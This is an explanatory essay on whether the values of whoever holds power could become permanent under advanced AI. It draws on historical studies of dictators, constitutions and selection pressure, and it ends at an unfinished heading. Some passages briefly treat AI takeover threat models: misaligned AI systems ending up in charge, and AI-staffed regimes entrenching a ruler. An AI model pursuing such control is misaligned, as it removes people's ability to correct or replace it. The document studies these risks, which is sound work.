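# Would the preferences of the powerful stay stable under transformative technology?

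## What does it mean for the preferences of the powerful to be locked in?

Value lock-in is the idea that the values of whoever holds power at some point could determine the character of civilisation for a very long time, in the extreme case for as long as civilisation lasts. Philosophers and AI researchers discuss it mostly in connection with transformative technology, which changes society about as much as farming or industry did. Advanced AI is the leading candidate. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), observes that many emperors and dictators would have liked to keep their societies unchanged for ever but could not, because they aged and died, new generations replaced the old, their governments saw only a fraction of what went on, and rivals attacked. He expects new technology to weaken most of these obstacles but is much less sure about the rivals. Other writers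 doubt that anyone's values would survive so long.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill imagines that Stalin had been able in the 1950s to upload his mind to a computer, or to train an AI system to imitate his personality closely. Ageing would no longer have threatened him, and he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could have lasted indefinitely if nobody outside it interfered. The real Stalin died in 1953, and his successors were denouncing him within three years.

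The case removes two old weaknesses of dictatorship, the death of the leader and the doubtful loyalty of his staff. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the second point more generally in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that no regime can easily ensure its human supporters stay loyal, and that AI supporters would make this much easier. But copies of a leader would not automatically be loyal to him. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), the most detailed treatment of the subject, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman note that human goals are partly about oneself, so copies of one brain could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. Copies of Stalin, for example, might each want to be the one in charge. For this reason among others, they expect a ruler who wants stability to do better with newly designed AI systems than with copies of people.

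### The terms

An actor's preferences, or values, are the things it would choose to bring about for their own sake. A man who wants money only to build churches has a preference for churches but not for money. Value drift is a change in an actor's values that its earlier self would not have endorsed, so a ruler who changes his values after hearing a good argument has not drifted if he always wanted good arguments to move him.

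Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Finnveden and colleagues assume AI of roughly this level in their argument, and nothing far beyond it. Alignment means making such a system pursue the goals its makers intend. Whole-brain emulation, the technology in the Stalin story, is a computer copy of a particular person's brain that thinks and chooses as that person would. It could help lock in that person's preferences because later generations could ask the copy new questions. By contrast, nobody can ask the writers of the Bible about a moral problem created by a modern invention, and the text they left is too short to settle it.

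A dominant institution is an organisation whose military and economic power no rival on Earth can contest. The related term "singleton" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), who defined it in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that enforced itself everywhere. A world government would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth. Bostrom thought a singleton might be stable forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies developed far enough. The definition doesn't specify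 whose preferences a singleton serves, and a singleton could contain a great variety of people pursuing quite different ends.

### Three ways of defining lock-in

In social science, lock-in is related to path dependence, which means that an outcome depends on earlier events that could easily have gone another way. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) uses path dependence for the way history steers a trajectory, and lock-in for the processes that make a particular choice hard to reverse. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of the environmental risks of AI, draws a stricter distinction, in which path dependence makes some future choices harder than others and lock-in makes the alternatives unavailable. Under either definition, lock-in can happen without anyone having wanted the result. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) uses the term in a rather different sense that has little to do with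 rulers. There it means that feedback between people and language models entrenches confident false beliefs across a whole population.

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) extended the term "lock-in" to the fate of civilisation, describing existential catastrophe as getting locked into a bad set of futures through extinction, a collapse without recovery or a lasting dystopia. On his definition, lock-in has happened when key aspects of civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". This is close to the ordinary meaning, but Finnveden and colleagues reject the definition because "impossible" has to mean impossible for someone, and it is often unclear whom to count. For example, an AI system that runs a country might have every physical means of amending the constitution, but its makers designed it to dislike doing so. Whether amendment is impossible then depends on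 whether the system counts as someone who could amend the constitution or as an obstacle to amending it.

They define lock-in by uncertainty instead. A feature of the world is locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer possibilities keeping more than a trivial probability. The probabilities are those of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours and knows far more than we do, but still treats the weather and the DNA of future people as random. If this observer gave each of ten ideologies a one-in-ten chance of prevailing in the long run, and a year later gave one of them a nine-in-ten chance, a lock-in event took place during that year. Global value lock-in is the case in which the feature is the values of powerful actors. Many different values might have ended up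 in power before the lock-in, but afterwards all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to leave it.

Surprisingly, human extinction is a lock-in event under this definition. So is the moment when many independent groups set off to settle space in different directions, if this makes global coordination permanently infeasible, even though no single ruler has got what he wanted. Finnveden and colleagues also acknowledge the drawback that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze one person's current best guess from the settled view of a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but is unlikely to hear a new one.

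MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows and then largely abandons the term. "Lock-in" suggests a state nobody can escape, but in the cases he most fears, the rulers could change their views and alter society at any time and never do. Defining it as a state that persists does not help either. Too loose an account of "persists" includes cases nobody would call lock-in, while too strict an account excludes a society confined to an endless cycle of boom and bust. It would also exclude a case he thinks important. Suppose either the United States or China becomes the dominant world power after superintelligent AI arrives. The winner's regime might change beyond recognition over the following centuries, yet the long-run future could still be better or worse because of which country won.

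MacAskill therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". It applies to an effect that could easily not have occurred, that lasts, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of the life of civilisation, and that predictably changes how good we should expect the future to be. On this view, lock-in is a large amount of predictable path dependence, and there is no sharp line where it begins. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on how lock-in might come about, credits MacAskill's phrase with precision but keeps "lock-in" because it is short.

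### What might last, and what might change

At least four different things could be stable: one person's values, a group's values, the identity of whoever holds power, and the resulting state of the world. In the Stalin story all four last together, but some could last without the others.

MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who uses a future self-modification technique to make his faith unshakeable. If he has no office or followers, his values last as long as he does, but his church, his government and the rest of the world keep changing. A group's values can outlive all its members. MacAskill's example is the American founders, whose liberal principles have survived in modified but recognisable form for about 250 years, even though everyone in charge has been replaced and the economy has been transformed.

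A group or person can also stay in power while their values change. The Chinese Communist Party has governed since 1949, and the economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, argues that succession from one leader to the next was by far the biggest source of ideological change in communist China, as in the Soviet Union. A dictator who never died might likewise change his values while in power. Lastly, a state of the world can last even if nobody living in it wants it. Ord's classification of dystopias, as the EA Forum summarises it, calls this kind "undesired". Each person might prefer almost anything else but have no way of getting the others to help change it.

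The relevant evidence depends on which of these meanings is at issue. Figures on how long dictators stay in office help show whether the same people remain in power, and long-term personality studies help show whether individuals' values change, but neither is much help with the other question. MacAskill considers the persistence of values much more important than the survival of a particular person or regime.

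He counts as values even those that specify how they should be revised, so locking in a value can mean locking in a procedure for making decisions instead of a particular decision. Two of the goals that Finnveden and colleagues think AGI could preserve are a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction and a rule that civilisation's decisions be democratic. Unlike the ban, the democratic rule fixes only how decisions are made, and the people who adopt it may have no idea what later voters will want. Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution of this kind as stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection, and they think that building one could plausibly be good. It might need some of the same means of enforcement as a rigid regime, since somebody has to stop a future strongman from abolishing the vote.

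Under the uncertainty definition, a voting rule that is certain to survive is locked in, but the policies it produces are not, as long as the votes remain hard to predict. If honest reflection led everyone to the same conclusions from any starting point, however, locking in that procedure would also lock in the outcome. A procedure can also protect whatever it started with. For example, someone who wants to obey a certain religious teacher, and wants to keep wanting to, will use any power of self-revision to protect the teacher's authority. A group that starts with only a procedure may also gradually become so sure of its conclusions over hundreds of years that it is very unlikely ever to abandon them, with no single day on which lock-in happened.

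### Five possible futures

Finnveden and colleagues set their claim beside four rivals. The five views of the long run are:

- A. Extinction: humanity will almost certainly die out within the next million years.
- B. Evolution toward fitness: under Darwinian pressure, intelligent life will spread through the stars and rapidly evolve toward maximal reproduction.
- C. Moral convergence: reflection will reliably lead intelligent life to one particular "higher" goal, such as the happiness of all creatures.
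- D. Permanent unpredictability: at no point will anyone be able to foresee what intelligent beings will choose to do over the following thousand years.
- E. Contingent stability: many features of society could become stable for millions or trillions of years, in many different shapes, and early events decide which.

On views A, B and C, the outcome is more or less settled already, and it makes little difference who holds power when AGI arrives. On view D, who holds power matters for a while, but the effects eventually disappear. E is the only view on which the preferences of the powerful have a lasting effect. Finnveden and colleagues defend E as a claim about what is feasible, and they allow that the world might still tend strongly toward A, B or C even though stability is feasible.

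They think D unlikely, partly because of an argument that Karnofsky also makes. A society that has not locked anything in can still do so in any later year, whereas one that has may never go back. If the chance of entering a stable state were one in a thousand each year, a society would have about a 37 per cent chance of staying open for a thousand years and less than a one in 20,000 chance of staying open for ten thousand. This calculation assumes that the yearly chance does not fall towards zero. A society might deliberately push it down, and one of Karnofsky's three long-run futures is "true dynamism", maintained by measures against both lock-in and unrestrained competition. But measures that work for ever are also a kind of stability, because somebody would have chosen openness early and made that choice permanent.

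### The argument in five premises

Riedel's *Value lock-in notes* (2021) set out an early version of the case, which involved a single AGI with stable goals. Restated in terms of the preferences of the powerful, the case needs five premises.

1. Preferences can decide outcomes. This fails if competition or physical limits force much the same future on whoever rules.
2. Preferences can last. This fails if the values of people and AI systems shift with age, power or new knowledge, whatever anyone does to preserve them.
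3. Their holders would want them to last. This fails if most powerful actors would rather leave room to change their minds.
4. Institutions can carry them out faithfully. This fails if nobody can align AI systems, or if aligned systems slowly go astray.
5. Somebody can hold power for long enough. This fails if rivals, rebels or disasters eventually bring down every regime.

If all five premises hold, whoever is in power when the technology matures could ensure that their own values shape the long-run future. If the premises were independent and each had a probability of 80 per cent, the probability that all five were true would be only about a third. They are not independent, however, since a ruler who feels secure has more time and more reason to work on the other problems.

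Nor is every premise strictly necessary. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the world's values might settle without anyone trying to settle them if nearly all important technologies had been invented, human ageing had ended, AI could be cheaply and stably aligned with any goal, and AI systems were equally good at gaining resources whatever their final goals. In that case, the third premise would not be needed. If the fourth premise fails because alignment proves impossible or comes too late, they expect misaligned AI systems to end up in charge, so the powerful whose preferences counted would be machines.

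The economist Robin Hanson objects to the second and fifth premises taken together. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a reply to an earlier book of MacAskill's, he says the argument requires one power to keep its values stable and also to impose its will everywhere, for ever. The only scenario he thinks comes close is Bostrom's "foom", in which a single AI system improves so fast that it leaves every rival behind, and he has long been sceptical of it. He adds that even a power that ruled Earth would face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. That is a reason to doubt that lock-in could last for ever, but it barely affects the claim of Finnveden and colleagues, who need it to last only a few million years. The more serious objection is that the argument needs a single power to dominate all others. MacAskill answers in the later essay that several powers could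 each keep their own values if technology made territory much easier to hold than to take.

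## Have the preferences of rulers shaped history, or have circumstances?

The argument's first premise is that preferences can decide outcomes. If technology and competition have always determined how people live and what they value, a future ruler may have little to decide, however secure he is. The premise looks safer if individual rulers have often changed the course of their countries, but then we need to explain why none of those changes lasted.

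### Energy, war and trade

The historian Ian Morris makes the broadest case for circumstances in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015). He divides societies by their main way of capturing energy and argues that each way favours different moral values. Foragers capture only a few thousand kilocalories per person per day, counting fuel and materials as well as food. They live in small, mobile bands in which nobody can store much wealth or force the others to obey, and they mostly disapprove of inequality. Farming feeds many more people on the same land, but it also creates property to defend and inherit, and work to organise. Farming societies that accepted kings, lords and male heads of households managed property and work better than their egalitarian neighbours and outgrew them. Fossil fuels then raised energy capture in the United States to more than 200,000 kilocalories per person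 per day. Industrial economies need large, mobile and educated workforces. Inherited rank and the exclusion of women made such workforces harder to build, and approval of both declined.

Morris argues that the values which spread are those that suit the energy system, though he doesn't deny that people hold their values sincerely or that reformers argue for new ones. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, and steep hierarchies later appeared in most of them, which is some evidence for his claim. But the theory covers only a few broad attitudes, averaged over very long periods. Liberal, fascist and communist states all ran on fossil fuels, and the differences between them mattered a great deal to the people who lived in them.

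Morris's argument depends on some process that selects the values that fit. The political scientist Allan Dafoe describes one in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), which he calls "military-economic adaptationism". People can usually organise themselves around a new technology in several ways, some of which bring more wealth or military power than others. Groups that adopt the more advantageous ways grow, and their rivals must copy them, submit or become irrelevant. Eventually, only the competitive arrangements survive, whether or not anybody wanted them. Dafoe applies the idea to large scales and long periods in which competition is strong. He accepts that at smaller scales, such as the design of a single product, people's choices visibly shape the technology.

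The Forethought report by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman gives a good example, though for a different purpose. While Japan was fairly isolated, it almost completely suppressed the use of guns. After a US fleet arrived in 1853, the Japanese government began to re-equip with firearms, presumably because it feared a conflict with well-armed outsiders. This rearmament is what we would expect from Dafoe's mechanism. Before 1853, when that mechanism was absent, Japan's rulers kept an important military technology out of use for generations, as they preferred. The example doesn't show whether competition would constrain future powers in the same way.

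In a 2018 talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Ben Garfinkel grants that AI may change the world as much as farming or industry did, but denies that this alone gives people living at the time much influence over the long run. They have that influence only if an outcome is still undecided, will last once decided, and has consequences they can foresee. He finds it hard to imagine what anyone could have done early in the development of electricity, the steam engine, the wheel or steel to have a lasting and foreseeably positive effect. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industry to go well for people today would have had very few ways to bring that about.

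Farming is an even clearer case of circumstances shaping history. According to Roots of Progress' *The surrender of the gods, part 1*, foragers probably did not choose agriculture. Rising population density or a changing climate pushed them into it, and they could not direct their societies or understand that such a large change was under way.

Garfinkel also says that long-lasting lock-in is rare in history. The major religions are the most prominent examples, and he thinks few other choices have persisted for even hundreds of years. His doubts apply more to a reformer than to a tyrant, because a reformer has to predict what will be good for people in very different conditions. A ruler who just wants his own dynasty or creed to survive has to predict what will preserve it, but not whether its survival will be good for anyone. People today are also discussing the effects of advanced AI before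 it exists, which no forager could have done for farming, and this gives them some foresight but not control.

### What happens when a leader dies

The influence of individual rulers is hard to measure because they often lose power for reasons connected with the state of the country. If the economy recovers after a coup, the slump might have caused the coup, and the recovery might have happened anyway. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoid this problem by studying leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, because the timing of these deaths has little to do with the economy.

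The two economists collected data on 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of the 105 who died in office, they excluded 28 who were assassinated, since political or economic trouble might have provoked the killings. They also excluded 15 for whom growth figures were missing and five who died too soon after a previous leader's death to separate the two effects, which left 57 deaths. Growth in the years before did not predict when these deaths happened, which supports the claim that their timing was close to random.

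For each death, Jones and Olken compared average economic growth in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Growth fluctuates a good deal in any country, so they tested whether it changed more across these deaths than it normally would. They squared each change, divided the square by the variance that ordinary fluctuations would produce, and averaged the results. The average was 1.31, compared with the value of about 1 expected if leaders made no difference.

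The excess of 0.31 gives an estimate of how much leaders matter. Yearly growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. If successive leaders are independent draws from a pool of varying quality, the effect of a leader one standard deviation better than average is

√(0.31 × 6² ÷ 5) ≈ 1.5 percentage points of growth per year.

This is a large effect, since many countries grow by only two or three per cent a year. The evidence is moderately strong. If leaders had no influence, a result this extreme would occur about 6 per cent of the time on one of the two statistical tests and 2 per cent on the other. When Jones and Olken repeated the analysis with the deaths dated five or six years too early, the effect vanished, as it should.

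The influence was concentrated in autocracies. For the 29 autocrats the ratio was 1.62, equivalent to 2.1 percentage points of growth a year, while for the 22 democratic leaders it was 1.00, with no detectable effect. China's economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and by 5.9 per cent afterwards. In Mozambique, the economy shrank by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4 per cent a year after he died in a plane crash. The results were clearest for the nine autocrats who ruled without political parties. Across all 57 deaths, growth was about as likely to fall as to rise.

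The result for democracies is less informative than it looks. It rests on only twenty-two deaths, and Jones and Olken point out that their tests miss leaders' influence whenever successors resemble the people they replace. If a prime minister's party picks a deputy with the same views, little will change, even if both have a great deal of power.

Rulers who want permanence usually care more about institutions than about growth. Jones and Olken studied institutions in *Hit or Miss?* (2009) by comparing successful assassinations with failed ones. Once someone has fired a gun or planted a bomb, whether the leader dies depends a lot on luck, even though assassins don't choose their moment at random. In 1939, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off there. The data covered 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 were fatal. A country was about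 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was killed than after a failed attempt. Killing democratic leaders had no comparable effect on institutions. Some of the 13-point gap may come from the failed attempts, because an autocrat who survives an attack may tighten his control.

Jones and Olken place their results close to the views of the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that individual leaders could matter a great deal where bureaucracy and custom did not constrain them. This fits well with Dafoe's theory, since both imply that a ruler's preferences count for more when he faces fewer constraints. The main difference is that Weber studied domestic institutions, while Dafoe studies foreign rivals. The argument for lock-in is about what would happen if one actor escaped both kinds of constraint.

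Neither study provides much evidence about influence over centuries. The growth study compares five-year periods, with similar results for three and seven years. It also detects a leader's influence by what changes after he dies, so it can miss influence that outlasts him. If a dictator's successors continued his system unaltered for 500 years, growth would not change at his death and he would appear to have had no influence, although he had come closer to lock-in than anyone else in the sample. Mao, by contrast, appears influential partly because Deng Xiaoping abandoned so much of what he had done. The studies therefore provide good evidence that some rulers have changed their countries, but no evidence that any of them could make the change permanent.

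### Why regimes that were meant to last did not

Foreign powers have ended many regimes. The Nazis spoke of a Thousand-Year Reich, but their regime lasted 12 years, until Germany lost the Second World War. The Aztec empire lasted about a century, until Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded it. Foreigners can also undermine a regime without attacking it. Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

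Even when a ruler is never overthrown, his successor can undo what he wanted. Francisco Franco ruled Spain for 36 years and chose Juan Carlos to succeed him as head of state. Franco died of heart failure in 1975, and Spain held free elections in 1977. A ruler can choose an heir and supervise his education, but once dead he cannot punish the heir for changing course. The heir may also win support easily by blaming his predecessor.

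New technology can change a society's values even when its institutions stay the same. The Forethought report gives the example of the printing press, which played a significant part in the spread of Protestantism. The Catholic Church had opposed heresies with considerable success for centuries, when they could spread only through preaching and hand-copied texts. Printing changed which ideas could spread, and the Church could not stop every press in Europe.

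Revolts can succeed because a regime's soldiers abandon it or because rebels defeat them. In Romania in December 1989, the army went over to the protesters, and Nicolae Ceaușescu was dead within days. In Haiti, enslaved people and their allies defeated an army that Napoleon had sent to restore French control, even though that army fought for him. AI might give a regime completely loyal soldiers. The regime would then be safe from the first kind of revolt but not necessarily from the second, which depends on how strong the two sides are.

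Constitutions are attempts at permanence too, although most of their drafters want to bind their successors much less tightly than a dictator would. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that national constitutions since 1789 had lasted about 19 years on average. Coincidentally, Thomas Jefferson had proposed in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years, so that no generation could govern the next. Elkins and colleagues also found that constitutions lasted longer if they were easy to amend, detailed, and made with the participation of many groups. The first of these findings implies that a constitution can last because its rules are easy to change, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to fix particular rules forever.

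But how long a constitution lasts is a poor measure of how long its values last. The United States has had the same constitution since 1789, and in that time has abolished slavery and given women the vote. France has replaced its constitution many times since the Revolution, but the revolutionaries' ideals are still inscribed on its public buildings. Religious values have also outlived many governments. Christianity, for example, survived the fall of the Roman state that had adopted it. So the short lives of governments do not prove that values are equally short-lived. This matters because MacAskill, as the previous section explained, is more concerned about values than about regimes.

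### How much would it matter if dictators did not age?

Death is the obstacle that technology seems most likely to remove, and Caplan and Anders Sandberg disagree sharply about what would follow. Caplan attributes ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China mainly to succession, and he gives an 80 per cent probability that an immortal Stalin would still be ruling Russia. Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explained why he disagrees in a podcast interview, published by Wiblin and Harris (2018) as *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*.

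Sandberg used data on political leaders to fit a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard way of estimating how age and other factors change the chance of losing power at any given time. He then used the model to estimate how long rulers would stay in power if they did not age. Authoritarian leaders currently last about 12 years on average, and in the model they lasted only about four years longer without ageing.

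Relatively few dictators stay in power until old age removes them. A new dictator is in great danger because he has many enemies. The danger falls as he gets rid of his competitors, then slowly rises again, partly because he is getting old. According to Sandberg, most dictators who lose power lose it to the powerful people around them. Those people would still be there if nobody aged, and they might become less patient because they could no longer wait for the leader to die of old age.

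Jones and Olken's data suggest the same, although they include democratic leaders. Only 77 of about 1,180 departures from office were natural or accidental deaths, but those deaths include many of the longest-ruling autocrats of the period: Franco, Mao after 27 years, Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Côte d'Ivoire after 33 and Hafez al-Assad of Syria after almost 30. Ageing made little difference to the average dictator because something else usually ended his rule first, but it often ended the rule of the few who had survived every other threat.

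Caplan's and Sandberg's claims are therefore more compatible than they seem. Sandberg estimates how long the average ruler would stay in office without ageing. Caplan explains what changed the ideology of two unusually secure regimes, in which the party stayed in power and the leader's death was the main opportunity to change direction. For Stalin to have had an 80 per cent chance of staying in power for the 65 years from 1953 to the interview in 2018, his risk of losing it would have had to average about one in 290 per year. Sandberg's average reign of 16 years implies a risk of one in 16 per year, if the risk is constant. Stalin's risk was surely below average, because he had already killed most of his plausible rivals, but no one has given enough evidence that it was about 18 times lower.

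However, Sandberg described his work as playing around with a little statistical model, and in 2023 the Forethought report still listed the results as forthcoming. The past might also be a poor guide to the present. In *The Case Against Eternal Life*, Nyrup reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average age of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. He attributes the rise mainly to longer lives and to dictators getting better at avoiding removal. If colleagues and crowds now remove fewer dictators, age accounts for a larger share of the remaining risk to their rule, and ending ageing would extend that rule by more years than it would have in the past.

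Lock-in depends less on the average ruler than on the extreme cases. One immortal ruler with an unbreakable hold on a powerful state could be enough, even if a hundred others lost power within 20 years. We cannot estimate from historical data how common such rulers would be, because all past dictators were mortal and even the most secure ruled for only a few decades.

### Which causes of change could technology remove?

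Of the obstacles to permanence that Karnofsky lists, he thinks advances in science and technology could weaken five:

- Ageing and death. Medicine might end ageing. "Digital people", his name for minds that run on computers, would not age in the first place.
- Replacement of the population. If nobody dies, a territory soon holds as many people as it can support, and a new generation with new values never takes over.
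- Chaos, by which he means how little a government can see and control. Technology has already extended the reach of governments, and whoever controls the server on which digital people live could observe and alter everything in their world.
- Natural events such as droughts and shortages. A technologically advanced society could protect itself against most of these, and digital people would need few resources.
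- The search for improvement. Elected governments change things because they want to make people's lives better. Eventually there may be less left to improve, and some government may decide that it prefers to stop.

The sixth is competition between societies, and Karnofsky sees no strong reason to expect technology to remove it. A government with total control at home can still face an attack from abroad.

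His first four causes limit what rulers can do, but the fifth concerns what they want, so technology cannot settle it in the same way. A very rich society might lose interest in reform, but it might also have more time for it. Karnofsky's point that an open society can still close in any later year matters here only if someone in it is likely to want to close it, which is the third premise of the argument.

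Karnofsky's list leaves out new technology, which caused some of the largest changes in values in the past, including those Morris describes. The Forethought report addresses this by considering technological maturity, the point at which nearly all important technologies exist. After that, no invention could favour new values, because no important inventions would be left. Finnveden and colleagues think new technology could stop being an important source of change even earlier. They doubt that any invention would let a powerless faction overtake a coalition that already dominated the world, since new technology matters most when rival groups are fairly evenly matched.

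### Does past change predict future change?

According to the Forethought report, we know a good deal about why past empires fell and past creeds changed, so the fact that they all did is not enough to show that future ones will. If an army conquered one state and a careless heir transformed another, we can learn little from their histories about a state with no foreign enemies and a ruler who never dies. Similarly, the lack of a world government so far is weak evidence that nobody could establish one, because the technology to run one has not existed for long.

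The reply is sound, but it requires removing nearly every cause at once. Suppose four independent causes each have a one per cent chance of ending a regime in any year. The regime will last about 25 years on average. With one cause gone, it will last about 33, and with three gone, about 100. Sandberg's result for ageing follows the same arithmetic. To last a million years, a regime must reduce its total risk to about one in a million per year. If a single moderate risk remained, removing the familiar causes would not bring the total close to that figure.

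Finnveden and colleagues say that their list of causes is not meant to be complete. History is not much help in completing it, because a danger that struck about once in 5,000 years would rarely have had time to affect regimes that invasions, heirs and revolts brought down within a century or two. So if such dangers exist, we should not expect to have noticed them. They may not exist, in which case removing the known causes would be enough.

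The great religions are perhaps the best place to look, since they have survived conquest, revolt and the deaths of all their founders, but they have also changed. The medieval Catholic Church condemned lending at interest and later came to accept it, though no conqueror forced the change and the Church still revered the same scriptures. Believers may always find new readings of old commitments, even when all else is held constant, but this case is weak evidence for that because generations of clergy had come and gone and commerce had transformed the economy. The causes already listed may explain the change perfectly well.

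## Would competition and physical limits leave room for anyone's preferences?

Even if some past rulers changed their countries, future rulers may have less freedom. Physical laws will limit even the most advanced civilisation, and rivals could overtake anyone who spends resources on something other than competing. If these constraints are strong enough, the future will turn out much the same no matter who holds power when the technology arrives, and the first premise of the argument for lock-in is false.

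### What physics settles

Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun radiates about 20 trillion times as much. Our galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, and a civilisation that set out soon could in principle reach billions of other galaxies. Energy use could therefore grow by a factor of something like 10³³, which is enormous but finite. The speed of light limits how fast this energy can be collected. The expansion of the universe has already put most of the galaxies we can see permanently out of reach, and the stars will eventually burn out.

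Growth at present rates would run into these limits surprisingly soon. *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach* quotes a calculation by Robin Hanson, in which a return of 2 per cent a year multiplies an investment by more than 10¹⁰⁰ in 12,000 years. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) points out that settling space would not allow endless exponential growth either, because each new settler or machine takes up room. If a civilisation has expanded in all directions at the speed of light for t years, its volume grows by a fraction of about 3/t per year, which is 1 per cent after 300 years and 0.003 per cent after 100,000.

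These limits make some preferences impossible to satisfy. Nobody can have endless growth, and nobody can live for ever if usable energy eventually runs out. An emperor could not govern the galaxy day by day, because even at the speed of light his orders could take about 100,000 years to arrive. But most preferences concern what to do with resources, and physics hardly restricts that. A star's output is limited, but it could power temples, computers running happy minds, or factories making paperclips.

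Some uses do carry more risk than others. Computers can use less energy per operation at lower temperatures, so someone who wants as much computation as possible might store energy for trillions of years while the universe cools. The plan fails if anyone steals the store in the meantime, a risk that comes from other people rather than from physics and is much smaller for someone who wants to use the energy at once.

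### How competition could decide which values survive

Selection is the spread of some values because their holders survive, grow or win more often. It can transform a society even if nobody ever changes their mind. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes two ways selection could remove nearly everything people care about while technology and intelligence keep advancing.

In Bostrom's first scenario, people live as whole-brain emulations and outsource more and more of their mental work. Someone with accounts to do rents time on an arithmetic module and no longer knows any arithmetic. Later he rents modules for language and for decisions about his own life. People who insist on doing these things themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, may enjoy it, but they are less efficient and are gradually outcompeted. Eventually the economy may consist of modules trading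 with one another, with no conscious being anywhere. In the second scenario, minds remain conscious, but those that do dull work all the time spread, and humour, love, sport and art disappear. Bostrom does not predict either outcome, but he argues that we have no good reason to be confident that evolution will go better.

Rich countries today look nothing like that, and Bostrom says this is because human nature has not adapted to modern conditions. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank that would take him, but few men want this. Even people who want enormous families can have only about one child a year, and each child takes more than a decade to mature. An emulation could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would already be an adult. If emulations could copy themselves freely, their numbers might double within days. No economy could grow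 that fast, so average income would fall close to subsistence, and any welfare programme that guaranteed more would go bankrupt. Those who spent income on anything other than work and copying would soon be a tiny minority.

Art and play might survive as displays of fitness, like the peacock's tail. Bostrom doubts it, because an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would make such displays unnecessary. Some displays are also worthless in themselves. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed by publicly destroying large amounts of wealth.

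In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His main historical example is the spread of farming. An evolutionary future need not be bad, and competition that people set up on purpose, as in a market or an election, does not make a future evolutionary. Assadi thinks such a future could come about in two ways. One set of practices might stay dominant indefinitely because anyone who abandons it loses, or competition might change what the dominant actors want. In the second case, ending the competition later would not restore the original values.

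Assadi also explains why recent history might make selection look weaker than it is. Technology has changed so fast since the industrial revolution that an institution suited to one level of technology becomes outdated before it can displace its rivals. If technology stopped advancing, there would be enough time for selection to take full effect. This complicates Finnveden and colleagues' claim that technological maturity would make values more stable, since maturity would also give the most competitive values time to displace the rest.

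### How fast would selection work?

Suppose that 1 per cent of the economy belongs to people whose values make them grow slightly faster than everyone else, by a constant difference of g in the yearly growth rate. Their holdings start at 1/99 of everyone else's, and after t years this ratio has grown by a factor of e^(gt). They own half the economy when the ratio reaches 1, so

t = ln(99) ÷ g ≈ 4.6 ÷ g.

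With an advantage of one percentage point a year, g is 0.01 and the takeover takes about 460 years. With a tenth of a point it takes about 4,600 years. In each case, going from half to 99 per cent takes as long again. The argument for lock-in is about millions of years, so even an advantage of a thousandth of a point would be enough if it lasted.

It might not last. If all growth stopped after 200 years and nobody could take anyone else's property, the faster group's share of the economy would stay at about 7 per cent in the first case and 1.2 per cent in the second. If property were not secure, a group could still expand by conquest after growth ended, and if growth continued, the slower group could own a shrinking fraction of the total even while keeping everything it had. Bostrom distinguishes this loss of share from a loss of resources, but he regards it as a disaster too, because the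 faster group uses up resources that could have gone to something better. To freeze the shares while growth continued, people would have to divide the unclaimed resources in advance, for example by giving every distant star an owner before anyone set out, and then enforce the division.

Physical limits also restrict how far selection through growth can go. Suppose a minority starts with 1 per cent of the economy and its growth rate is a tenth higher than everyone else's, say 2.2 per cent against 2 per cent. It reaches half the economy only after everyone else has grown by a factor of 99¹⁰, or about 10²⁰. If its growth rate is only a hundredth higher, everyone else must first grow by a factor of about 10²⁰⁰, and there isn't enough energy for that. With room for growth by a factor of about 10³³, as in the energy estimate above, the minority would need a growth rate about 6 per cent higher than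 its rivals' to reach half before growth ended. With a growth rate 2 per cent higher, it would finish with less than 5 per cent of the economy.

This calculation is rough, and people may learn to use energy far more efficiently. But it suggests that a small handicap would not necessarily eliminate those who have it in an economy where everyone builds on what they already own.

### The race for unclaimed territory

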